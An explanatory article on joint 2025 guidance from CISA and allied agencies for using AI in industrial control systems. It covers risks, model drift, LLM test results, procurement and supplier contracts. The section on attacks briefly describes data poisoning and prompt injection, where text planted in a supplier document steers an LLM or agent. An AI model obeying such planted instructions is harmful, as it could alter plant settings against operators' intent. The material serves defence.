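# The 2025 CISA and Allied Principles for Using AI in Operational Technology

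## What is the guidance, and who wrote it?

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is a 25-page guide to using artificial intelligence (AI) in the equipment that controls physical processes. It is for organisations that run power, water, transport and similar systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with seven other agencies and published it on 3 December 2025. The advice is voluntary and ranges from deciding whether to use AI at all to planning for when the AI fails.

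Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. It includes the controls of a power station or a railway, as well as everyday systems such as building ventilation and electronic door locks.

### The parts of a plant

Suppose a small waterworks draws water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine and pumps it to a tank above a town. A sensor in the outgoing pipe measures the chlorine level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs fixed logic, compares the reading with a target called the set point and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* of September 2023. Such loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

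The works has several PLCs, and there are others at the tank and at pumping stations some miles away. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software connects them. A server polls each site at set intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples) and displays the readings on screens in a control room. A database called a historian stores the readings. The control-room operator watches the screens for alarms and can send a new set point to a PLC, which continues to handle the moment-to-moment control.

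Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a fixed limit. At the waterworks, it might cut power to the dosing pump when chlorine gets too high, regardless of what the PLC is doing. NIST associates these systems mainly with chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, so a small waterworks may well not have one. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls would not disable them, but some modern designs let the two exchange data.

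### How OT differs from office computing

Plants now use many of the same computers, operating systems and network protocols as offices, but faults in plants have different consequences. A crashed billing server delays bills, whereas a fault in a water plant's dosing control may lead people to drink wrongly treated water. ASD's ACSC's *Principles of operational technology cyber security* says that plant managers have to account for threats to life in daily decisions, while managers of office systems can pursue rapid development without worrying about them. This affects even routine tasks such as backups, which may travel over the same nearly full network as time-critical safety messages.

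Timing requirements are also stricter in operational technology. An office network can tolerate some delay and variation in delay that a control loop cannot. Some processes are automated partly because they need faster or more regular responses than people can manage.

OT components also typically last 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment, according to NIST. Many plants run operating systems that the vendor no longer patches, on machines that lack encryption, error logging or even password protection and don't have enough memory to add them. When an update is available, both the vendor and the user need to test it first, and the plant may have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead.

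OT security therefore has different priorities from office security, which usually starts with keeping data confidential and correct. OT security typically ranks integrity and availability (systems working when people need them) above confidentiality, and safety above all three. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

CISA and its partners define "safety" and "security" because both words have other meanings elsewhere. Safety means functional safety, the protection of people and property from harm by the physical process. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems, so the theft of a network diagram is a security failure even if nobody gets hurt.

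### The Purdue Model

Engineers often draw an industrial network as a stack of levels. The guidance takes its version from *Controlling network access to ICS systems*, a blog post on industrial control systems (ICS) by Santander Pelaez (2023). At the waterworks, level 0 would hold the chlorine sensor and the dosing pump, level 1 the PLCs, level 2 the SCADA software and control-room screens, and level 3 site-wide functions such as the historian. These four levels are OT. Level 4 is the local business network, with its office computers and printers, and level 5 holds corporate services such as email and billing. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters most for security. Plants commonly guard it with firewalls and an intermediate zone, so that no traffic passes directly from the office to the controls.

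Researchers at Purdue University devised the Purdue model in the early 1990s, but not as a security design. Mathezer, in *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the training organisation SANS, explains that security staff adopted it anyway because devices lower in the stack have more power over the process and fewer defences of their own, so they depend on barriers higher up.

Critics say the model no longer fits, because plants now send live data to cloud services and are no longer closed hierarchies. At a 2019 conference debate that Mathezer recounts, Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of office and plant networks had made the model obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that it was probably obsolete as a network architecture, but defended it as a way of seeing how the pieces layer and why anyone wanted a hierarchy. The guidance is closer to Langill's view. It describes the model as still widely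 accepted and uses it to sort applications of AI, with predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5.

Real plants do not always follow the network diagram, whether or not they use the cloud. Santander Pelaez searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, and found 499 industrial control screens open to anyone, almost half of them through remote-desktop software that required no login. The search also found 25,234 devices that use Modbus, a common industrial protocol.

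### Authors and legal status

Nine agencies from seven countries jointly issued the guidance. The American agencies are CISA, the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The others are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Several companies, including BP and Cisco, contributed.

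The guidance is for critical infrastructure "owners and operators", the organisations that own or run the plant. According to its disclaimer, the document creates no policies, imposes no requirements and mandates no actions, and "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". It also does not change existing law. An electricity company bound by rules on network access must still comply with them, and following the guidance would not by itself satisfy them.

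Wording elsewhere can make the guidance sound mandatory. The body often uses "should", and the conclusion calls following the four principles "essential". Official summaries are sometimes more strongly worded. The NSA (2025) press release lists, among the key mitigations, integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The corresponding passage of the guidance is milder, though neither is an order. It says infrastructure operators should weigh benefits against risks and consider whether an established technology would meet the need.

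### Which kinds of AI it covers

The agencies use a broad definition from US law, under which AI is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The agencies acknowledge that this covers a lot of equipment that plants have used for decades. They count as AI the "ladder logic" in a PLC (rules laid out like an electrical wiring diagram) and even one class of safety instrumented system.

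The guidance focuses on only part of what it defines as AI, namely machine learning, large language models and AI agents, because connecting these to OT raises more complex safety and security questions. Infrastructure operators may also apply the advice to statistical models and rule-based automation.

The waterworks could use all of these:

- Statistical modelling describes the relationship between variables with a formula, on the assumption that the data follow a certain distribution and the relationship is at least roughly linear. A forecast of tomorrow's water demand from the temperature would be a simple case.
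- Rule-based automation follows logic that an engineer wrote out in advance, such as starting a second pump when the tank falls below a certain level.
- A machine learning (ML) model learns its behaviour from data and can capture tangled, non-linear relationships. After training on years of vibration readings, one might flag a pump bearing that is close to failure.
- A large language model (LLM) is an ML model that takes and produces text, and could summarise the maintenance logs. Developers usually build some randomness into its output, so the same question can get different answers. That sits awkwardly with OT, where some systems need deterministic responses.
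- An AI agent uses AI models to decide on actions and carry them out by itself, for instance ordering the new bearing and booking the repair crew. Many agents run on LLMs, but the definition does not require it. Six of the same agencies published separate advice on agents in May 2026.

The agencies define an "AI-enabled OT system" as any OT system or network with at least one AI component. If the bearing model ran on the plant's network, the whole waterworks would count as one, even with no other AI. The agencies do not cover fairness, bias, ethics or the generation of harmful content, and refer readers to NIST's separate framework for AI risk for those subjects.

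### The four principles

The advice falls under four principles with thirteen subsections between them.

| Subsection | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **1. Understand AI** | |
| 1.1 Risks | Ten kinds of AI risk and their effects on a plant |
| 1.2 Secure development | Checking that developers built the system securely, and settling who is responsible for what |
| 1.3 Staff | Training people to question AI output and keep their manual skills |
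| **2. Consider AI use in the OT domain** | |
| 2.1 Business case | Comparing AI with established alternatives, with a fictional generator as the example |
| 2.2 Data | Controlling where plant data goes and who can use it |
| 2.3 Vendors | Finding out what AI a product contains and how to switch it off |
| 2.4 Integration | Old equipment, delay, cloud services and new routes for attackers |
| **3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks** | |
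| 3.1 Governance | Roles, policies, audits and commitment from senior leaders |
| 3.2 Existing security work | Adding AI to the risk assessments and controls already in place |
| 3.3 Testing | Trying the system away from the live plant first |
| 3.4 Regulation | Standards, certification and audit trails |
| **4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices** | |
| 4.1 Monitoring | Inventories, logs, safe limits and human involvement in decisions |
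| 4.2 Failsafes | Planning for AI failure in safety and incident procedures |

The fourth principle has two names. It is "Embed Safety and Security Practices Into AI and AI-Enabled OT Systems" in the introduction and conclusion, but the table of contents and body have "oversight and failsafe" in place of "safety and security". The NSA release and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* both use the introduction's wording, so readers who know the document through announcements will probably know that name. The body's wording better describes the principle's two subsections.

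### The documents behind it

Much of the advice predates the 2025 guidance. In November 2023, the British agency NCSC-UK, with CISA and others, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which divides the life of an AI system into secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. NCSC-NZ (2023), the New Zealand agency, counted 23 agencies behind it. The 2025 guidance repeats the four stages but renames one "secure procurement or development", which suits readers who will often buy their AI.

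The new audience matters more than the new name. The 2023 guidelines addressed companies that provide AI systems, on the reasoning that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks, so providers should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. In 2025 the agencies addressed users, such as water companies, and advised them to verify that their suppliers designed the systems securely and to negotiate for the information they need to check this.

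From the plant side came the OT principles, which ASD's ACSC (2024) released on 2 October 2024. There are six:

- safety is paramount
- knowledge of the business is crucial
- OT data is valuable and needs protection
- OT networks should be separate from all others
- the supply chain must be secure
- people are essential

Two earlier ideas appear almost unchanged in the AI guidance. The first is that plants should push data out of the OT network so that outside systems don't have to reach in for it. The second is that plants should give special protection to engineering records, such as network diagrams, because these stay accurate and useful to an attacker for years.

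The guidance refers readers to two other 2025 papers. *AI Data Security*, a joint paper that the NSA published in May, covers protecting the data that AI systems are trained on and take in. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, dated 13 January, covers purchasing and lists twelve security features to look for in OT products. It says attackers tend to target particular products rather than particular organizations, because one weakness in a widely sold controller exposes many plants at once. The US Environmental Protection Agency and Transportation Security Administration were among the twelve bodies that wrote *Secure by Demand*, but neither signed the AI guidance.

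NIST's description of OT is due for an update. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published on 22 January, NIST proposed new or expanded guidance on technologies in OT, including AI and machine learning.

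## What can go wrong when AI is added to a plant?

The possible failures depend on where in the plant the AI sits and what it can change. In the guidance's first table, CISA and its partners sort examples of AI by Purdue level, but they don't distinguish established uses from potential ones.

| Purdue level | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors supply data for training models or for spotting significant deviations |
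| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models in some newer PLCs detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Models search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the control-room operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Models predict maintenance needs from the historian's records and offer recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | LLMs and agents improve workflows; other AI analyses plant and office data together, for instance to find threats |

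The predictive models at the lower levels mostly take measurements as input and produce a number or a warning. The LLMs at the top may work on data exported from the plant.

The agencies name no plant that uses AI in any of these ways. They come closest when they say that some vendors build models into OT devices, for example to predict changes in a power grid's frequency. Two research trials give more concrete examples, though neither shows AI in service. *ECNN* (2025) presents a neural network that looks for anomalies in the vibration of industrial pumps and is small enough for battery-powered devices. In *FactoryLLM*, Pulse, Kang and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs answer maintenance questions from the manuals of a factory vehicle and its planning software.

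Keeping AI away from the machinery gives only partial protection. A chatbot on the business network cannot move a valve itself, but a technician might move one because the chatbot gave a wrong answer.

### Ten risks with four causes

The guidance's second table lists ten risks. They have four broad causes:

- **Attack:** someone manipulates the AI's data, model or software, or slips instructions into what it reads.
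- **Weakness of the model:** poor data, drift, outputs that nobody can explain, and unreliability, which includes hallucination.
- **Burden on the plant:** added complexity, poor fit with existing equipment, and trouble complying with regulations.
- **Effects on people:** alarm errors that distract control-room operators, and dependence on the AI.

The agencies cite no incident for any of the ten risks, and evidence from other sources is stronger for some than for others. Researchers have found drift in data from real production. They have also measured the reliability of ML and LLMs many times, but nearly always on simulators, laboratory rigs or question sets. The risks of attacks and of added burdens on the plant are mostly inferred from how the technology works.

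### Attacks on the AI

Attackers can target the data a model learns from, the model itself or the software that runs it. Poisoned training data might teach the waterworks' bearing model to treat signs of wear as normal. Collecting plant data in one place for AI also creates a target, because stolen data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the process. AI runs on ordinary computers and shares their older weaknesses, so it still needs access control, auditing and encryption.

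Prompt injection mainly concerns LLMs. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who can add text to that material, perhaps through a supplier's document, may be able to steer the output. The harm depends on what the LLM can do. If it only summarises maintenance logs, it might leave out a fault that a technician could still notice. An agent with permission to order parts or change settings could carry out the planted instruction before anyone read it.

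One experiment shows that a false input can displace an LLM's correct answer. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven LLMs records from a commercial semiconductor etching machine and then added a sentence containing a wrong diagnosis. Six of 23 initially correct answers changed to wrong ones, but none did when Kim only asked the same question again. The experiment involved no attacker and the sample is small, but the result suggests that a compromised tool could mislead an LLM that reads its output.

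### Poor data

A model needs examples of the faults it is supposed to find, and a well-run plant produces few of them. The agencies mention that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture, and that outdated systems and proprietary formats make sensor data hard to combine.

Poor data can also make a bad model look good. Many researchers test bearing-fault models by cutting vibration recordings into short pieces and dividing the pieces at random between training and testing. Pieces from the same bearing then end up in both sets, so the model can score well by recognising the bearing without learning what the fault looks like. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 40 of 41 studies using one popular dataset had designs that allowed this. In earlier comparisons, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around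 40–60% under stricter splits.

Those comparisons were also flawed, because the stricter split left fewer bearings for training. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data, and performance still dropped on bearings absent from its training data. Maintenance crews replace bearings, so a model trained only on the old ones may fail just after a repair.

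### How a model drifts

An accurate model can also get worse even if its software doesn't change. For illustration, suppose the waterworks fits a vibration sensor to a pump and trains a simple model on six months of hourly readings.

1. During training, the healthy pump vibrates at 2.0 millimetres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model raises an alarm above 2.6, three standard deviations over the average. A failing bearing produces about 3.0, so the alarm catches it. If the readings follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces about one false alarm a month.
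2. The pump wears, and its ordinary vibration creeps up by 0.02 a month. After 20 months the average is 2.4. The limit is now only one standard deviation away, so about 16% of readings exceed it. That makes some 114 false alarms a month from a pump that is worn but serviceable.
3. The works then fits a new impeller, which brings the average back to 2.0, and begins running the pump more slowly at night to save electricity. At the lower speed the healthy pump vibrates at 1.2 and a failing bearing at 1.9. The alarm stays silent.

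During training, a reading of 1.9 meant the pump was healthy, but at night it means a bearing is failing. The 2026 review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* calls this concept drift, a change over time in P(*y*|*x*), the probability of an outcome *y* given the measurements *x*. The change may be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Prediction errors may rise only after the change has happened, which makes it harder to detect.

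Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Monitoring Method of Polymer Injection Molding Product Quality*, observed drift in real injection-moulding data. They trained a model on the first 100 production cycles to predict the weight of plastic parts. Their drift detector triggered updates at cycles 236 and 364, and the two updates cut prediction error by 42.3%. The drift came from differences between batches of nominally identical plastic, whose viscosity differed by 6.8% on average, and from a water leak in a temperature controller, which made the parts lighter until someone fixed it. A model at a waterworks would drift at a different pace, but for similar reasons. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of membrane processes such as water filtration, lists ageing membranes, seasonal changes in the incoming water, replaced sensors and new cleaning chemicals as causes.

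Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it takes time. In a simulated control system, *BALLAST* (2026) found that a model of the plant needed retraining once the equipment's behaviour had drifted by more than about 15%. It estimated that retraining would take two to four days, but did not measure this. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) says that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining take hours or days for models that estimate quantities a plant cannot measure continuously. Until the model is retrained, biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

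Automatic retraining avoids the wait, but if the pump's bearing deteriorates slowly while the model keeps learning from recent readings, the model may come to treat the failure as normal. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger in steel rolling, where starting a new product changes the sensor data in ways that can look like a breakdown. A model that adapts to every change can learn a real breakdown as if it were a new product. The paper's method, tried on simulated rolling-mill data, shows an expert how much each sensor contributes to the model's output and leaves the final judgement to the expert.

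### How an invented answer reaches a decision

LLMs can hallucinate, meaning that they produce a plausible but false answer. An example from the waterworks shows how one might get into a maintenance decision:

1. A pump bearing is running hot at night. The technician asks a chatbot at what temperature to stop the pump.
2. The chatbot's software searches the manuals. The right manual is missing from its files, so it retrieves pages about a similar pump.
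3. The LLM writes that the limit is 95°C and adds a section number in the usual format. The real limit is 80°C, but nothing in the wording distinguishes the invented figure from a genuine one.
4. The bearing is at 88°C. The technician finds the answer reasonable, leaves the pump running and writes "limit 95°C" in the shift log.
5. The next shift reads the log. The figure now looks like a colleague's knowledge, and nobody has a reason to check it.

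Giving an LLM the manuals reduces the risk. In the *FactoryLLM* trial, Pulse and colleagues asked the three models 30 maintenance questions, drawing on about 600 pages, and every model scored above 0.88 out of 1 for groundedness. Groundedness measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The score might not reveal the error above, because a faithful answer from the wrong manual also counts as grounded.

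A model can also diagnose a fault correctly but recommend the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating LLM advice in industry, gives the example of a reactor that has lost cooling. A model might identify the loss of cooling but recommend something that relies on a suspect flow reading, breaks a procedure or comes too late. The framework therefore assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, and counts "hold" or "escalate" as a valid action when the evidence is poor.

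Opacity makes such errors harder to find and correct. CISA and its partners warn that it can also lengthen recovery and hinder audits. Having the model explain its output is of limited help, because a sensible explanation does not prove that the model will follow the same logic in the next case. The agencies are unusually firm on safety, writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

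### What tests of LLMs have found

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what LLMs recommend after a monitoring rule has fired. They turned 118 expert-written rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about equipment such as chillers, boilers and pumps, and gave them to 29 LLMs. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.6%. For comparison, nine practitioners averaged 45.0% in a smaller human evaluation.

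The leader's score fell to 59.8% when the questions had ten possible answers instead of four. The researchers also reversed the conditions in the rules, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "none of the above" as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time, and none of the eight models in this test was right more than 24% of the time. Yet five experts mostly approved of another model's explanations on 27 ordinary questions. A technician who saw only ordinary alarms might reasonably come to trust such a model, and then get the usual answer for an unfamiliar fault that needs a different one.

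LLMs also did poorly with raw sensor data. *FactoryBench* (2026) has nearly 70,000 questions about recordings from industrial robots, covering what a robot is doing, how it will respond to an event and what would have happened otherwise. None of the six LLMs tested scored above 50% on these questions after correction for guessing. The six included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed.

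Kim tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in an arrangement that a plant might adopt, in which a specialist model makes a diagnosis and an LLM combines it with other evidence. The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare diagnostic methods. Each LLM chose among six diagnoses, first from a summary of the plant's measurements alone and then from the summary and the specialist model's answer together.

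| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLM alone, average of seven | 64.67% |
| LLM with the specialist's answer | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between LLM and specialist | 92.76% |

The specialist was a simple statistical classifier. Adding an LLM on top of it made the results worse on average, even though each was right in cases where the other was wrong. Most of the loss came from the LLM not adopting the specialist's correct answers. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the unaided LLM was wrong, and the LLM stayed wrong in 140 of them after seeing the specialist's answer. Results varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted nearly 97% of the specialist's correct answers when its own were wrong, but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its own correct answers and adopted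 none of the specialist's corrections.

More reasoning effort improved the LLMs' unaided answers but did not clearly close the gap. The result does not hold in every case. Kim chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to study, and most of the eligible comparisons on bearing data showed no clear difference. Still, the result suggests a simple check for an infrastructure operator who wants a chatbot to interpret an existing diagnostic model's output. The operator could compare the combination with the existing model alone.

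### How one fault spreads

The agencies also warn that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions". In a loosely coupled plant, a tank or a person often stands between one part of the process and the next. The tank above the town keeps taps running for a while after a pump stops. If one AI system used the same turbidity sensor to set the river intake, the chlorine dose and the pump schedule, a dirty sensor could make all three wrong at once.

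Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, give a worked case from a simulated chemical plant. LLM agents could start spare pumps and change set points, but could not bypass the plant's safety functions. In one scenario a leak opened in a drum that collects liquid from the top of a distillation column. Pumps return some of this liquid to the column and send the rest out as product. With GPT-5 nano as the agent and no check on its proposals, events went as follows:

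1. The leak lowered the level in the drum.
2. The agent lowered the set point for that level.
3. The level controller, working correctly, drew off more liquid to reach the new set point.
4. The drum emptied through the leak and the outlet together, and a safety function stopped the plant about 13 minutes after the leak began. With no agent, the plant would have run for about 36 minutes.

The controller and the safety function both worked correctly. The harm came from a command that was valid in itself but wrong for a leaking drum. When the researchers had a simulation test each proposal first, the system cut the plant's throughput and reduced the demand for liquid from the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

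Across all 20 fault scenarios, however, the agents usually helped. Without them, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. In the main comparison, it stopped in seven when unchecked agents ran on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, and in 13 when they ran on Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. The Llama figure rose to 15 when the model reviewed its own proposals, but fell to seven when a procedure with fixed rules was used instead.

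These are small models, so the results may understate what the leading ones can do. But the test favoured the agents in other ways. The simulated plant paused while they made decisions, which took between 8 seconds and nearly 7 minutes on average, depending on the set-up. The simulation that checked proposals was also a perfect copy of the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once.

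### Burdens on the plant and its staff

Some risks arise even when the AI gives good answers. A vibration model needs sensors, a data link, a computer and perhaps a converter between an old controller's protocol and the format the model uses. Any of these can fail, and staff have to understand all of them to trace a fault. CISA and its partners associate complexity with safety risks and harder troubleshooting, and they associate poor interoperability with higher maintenance costs and difficulty recovering. They give no measurements to support this, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any new equipment.

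Compliance risks are more specific to AI. A regulator may require a record of why a system made a decision, and an opaque model makes a reliable record hard to produce. Technical standards and rules are also still changing, so a system that complies when it is bought may need more work later to stay compliant.

The remaining two risks concern the people in the control room. False alarms from an AI system, like the worn pump's 114 a month, distract staff from real ones and may cause needless shutdowns. When a system is usually right, staff may overlook the problems it misses and may gradually lose the skill to run the plant without it.

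## When should an infrastructure operator use AI, and what should it ask of suppliers?

An infrastructure operator can avoid most of these risks by not installing AI, so CISA and its partners advise first asking whether the plant needs it. They recommend comparing AI with other technologies and considering whether an established one would do the job before pursuing something newer and more complex.

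If AI is still an option, the infrastructure operator should weigh security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety. It should judge the benefits and risks against what the system has to do. It should also ask whether it has the capacity to maintain the AI, and how much extra hardware, software and security equipment the AI would need.

If a replacement pump bearing takes ten days to reach the waterworks, the functional requirement might be two weeks' warning of a failure. Weekly checks by a technician with a handheld vibration meter might meet it. A fixed alarm limit in the PLC, with a second limit for slower running at night, might also be enough. If either works, an ML model that gives four weeks' warning adds little that the waterworks can use, and someone would have to retrain it, secure its server and investigate its false alarms. The model becomes a stronger candidate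 if the pumps run at so many speeds and loads that nobody can set sensible limits for them all.

Kim's tests, in which a simple statistical classifier outperformed the LLMs on average, give some support for trying the simpler option first.

The agencies give no weights, scores or pass mark, so two infrastructure operators with identical pumps could apply the assessment honestly and reach different conclusions. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because an hour of downtime costs one plant far more than another. But a manager who had already decided to buy AI could also easily use the assessment to justify the purchase. Operators would make this harder by writing down the requirement and the best conventional option before talking to a vendor.

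### The generator example

The agencies illustrate the test with a fictional organisation that is considering AI for predictive maintenance of an industrial generator. Generator failures are causing high downtime and maintenance costs. The organisation wants to detect potential failures 30 days in advance, which would leave time to order parts and plan an outage.

| Part of the assessment | What the example specifies | What a real assessment would still need |
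|---|---|---|
| Goal | 30 days' warning of potential failures | Which kinds of failure, and what share of them |
| Data | Past sensor readings and maintenance records; near-real-time processing of large datasets | How many past failures the records contain |
| Network | Data aggregation stays within 80% of bandwidth | Whether the limit applies to all traffic or only the AI's |
| Alarms | Erroneous alarms are "rare" and give context | A number |
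| Results | 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, 10% better overall equipment effectiveness | Starting values and a period for measuring the change |

The example also requires protection for the aggregated data and a log of any access or changes. It leaves out the first step of the test, which is to compare AI with an established alternative. The organisation starts with an AI system as its goal and never considers regular inspections or fixed limits on temperature and vibration. The example also omits the cost of the AI, the staff to maintain it, and a final decision.

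The only risk given in the example is that the organisation might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, especially if staff had come to rely on the model. The organisation would presumably save on maintenance partly by doing fewer routine inspections, and those inspections might have caught a fault that the model missed.

This omission could make a poor model look good. A model that never raised an alarm would cause no premature replacements and no false alarms. It would fail the requirement for "reliable predictive failure detection", but the example sets no number for that either. The operator would eventually discover the problem by missing the downtime target, perhaps only after an expensive breakdown. The agencies' later advice on monitoring does recommend working out what to expect for both false alarms and missed failures, but a manager who used the example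 as a template would leave out missed failures.

It is unclear whether the 80% bandwidth limit covers all network traffic or only the AI's. If a plant's existing traffic takes up half the network's capacity, a limit on all traffic leaves the AI another 30%. If the AI alone may use 80%, the combined traffic could exceed the network's capacity and delay control messages.

The targets of a 25% cut in downtime and a 10% gain in overall equipment effectiveness do not fit together well either. Engineers usually calculate overall equipment effectiveness as availability × performance × quality, where availability is the share of scheduled time that a machine runs. If the generator is down 10% of the time, a 25% cut in downtime raises availability from 90% to 92.5%, a relative gain of only 2.8%. The generator would have to start out down about 29% of the time for that cut to deliver the whole 10%.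 Otherwise the rest must come from performance or quality, and it isn't obvious how predicting failures would improve those by so much.

### Buying, building or customising

If the assessment favours AI, the infrastructure operator can buy a finished system, build its own, or work with a vendor to adapt an existing one. The agencies advise weighing the trade-offs, but the only advantage they describe is that building in-house gives complete control over design and implementation.

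A good reason to buy a model is that a vendor with many customers may have data on hundreds of bearing failures, while a single waterworks may have recorded three. However, the buyer knows only as much about the model as the vendor discloses. The agencies add that the plant's OT supplier should agree to the choice, which matters because the supplier's contract may restrict the use of other companies' software. For example, the *Software and Cloud Services Agreement* (2026) of Rockwell Automation, a large US maker of PLCs, bars customers from connecting such software to Rockwell's programming interfaces without written authorisation.

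Building an AI system in-house takes people who understand both machine learning and the plant, and the operator has to keep them for as long as the system runs. The operator also rarely has complete control over the system, because in-house teams often start from someone else's model or data. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* mentions separate international guidance, updated in March 2026, that warns of supply-chain risks from pre-trained models and third-party datasets.

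Customising a model can fit it to local conditions, but it adds another party to the supply chain. According to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Rockwell Automation to Advance Industrial Intelligence Through Edge-Based Generative AI* (2025), Rockwell further trained Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, an open-source language model from the chip company NVIDIA, for industrial work. A plant that uses the result depends on both companies, and a new version of NVIDIA's model could require more adaptation and testing.

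### Who is responsible for what

Whichever route it chooses, the infrastructure operator needs to agree with the AI maker, the OT supplier and any integrator or managed service provider on who does what. The agencies compare this to cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each secure part of the system. They describe four lifecycle stages but do not assign duties within them. For a bearing model that the waterworks buys and an integrator installs, a sensible division might be:

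| Stage | AI maker | OT supplier | Integrator | Infrastructure operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Protects the model and its training data | Specifies which connections its equipment can safely support | Designs the links between sensors, model and screens | Sets the requirements and decides what the AI may change |
| Secure procurement or development | Discloses the model's origin and known limits | Discloses AI in its own products and approves the combination | Passes on documents from both suppliers | Checks the claims and negotiates the contracts |
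| Secure deployment | Supplies test results and safe settings | Helps configure the equipment | Installs the system and restricts access to it | Tests the whole system and accepts or rejects it |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Updates the model and reports unsafe behaviour | Patches its equipment and checks that updates still work together | Repairs the links and records changes | Monitors results, trains staff and decides when to switch the AI off |

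Responsibility tends to be unclear where one supplier's product meets another's. Suppose the model misses a failing bearing because its software misreads data from an old controller. The AI maker could blame the connection, and the integrator could blame the model. Rockwell's agreement partly settles such disputes in advance. A customer who receives Rockwell software inside an integrator's product must turn only to the integrator about defects in that product or incompatibilities between it and the software. However, the integrator has no authority to offer warranties on Rockwell's software.

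Rockwell also caps its total liability at the licence fees paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. A flooded pump hall could easily cost more than that. Customers must also consult Rockwell and get its written consent before using the software where its failure could cause death, injury or severe damage. The bearing model would probably be acceptable, but AI that set the chlorine dose might not be. An infrastructure operator should check these terms while assessing the business case, because they could rule out the intended use.

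### What to ask suppliers

The agencies advise infrastructure operators to demand transparency and control over AI in OT products. Six requests follow from this advice:

- Disclosure of embedded AI. The contract should require explicit details of AI features, so that an ordinary software update doesn't bring in a model that nobody at the plant knows about.
- A software bill of materials and the model's origin. The vendor should explain how AI is built into the product, where its models come from and where they are hosted.
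- Notice of unsafe behaviour. The vendor should tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices may not cover this, because a model can give dangerous advice without any flaw that an attacker could exploit.
- Limits on the use of plant data. The agencies do not call for a ban on training with it. They suggest a data usage policy that covers where data is kept, how it travels and how it is encrypted and stored.
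- Operation without a constant internet link. Infrastructure operators should ask whether the product can run on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.
- A way to switch AI features off. The contract should specify when features can be disabled or enabled, and the infrastructure operator should have control.

Some of these requests go back to *Secure by Demand*, a purchasing guide that CISA and its partners published in January 2025. It recommended products that give the owner full autonomy over maintenance and changes, and manufacturers that deliver hardware and software bills of materials with the product.

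A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of the components in a piece of software. If researchers find a flaw in a common software library, a plant can search its SBOMs to see which products contain that library. But an ordinary SBOM may include little about an AI model's training or limits. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the final version of a draft that the guidance cites, applies to AI software but does not cover AI-specific additions.

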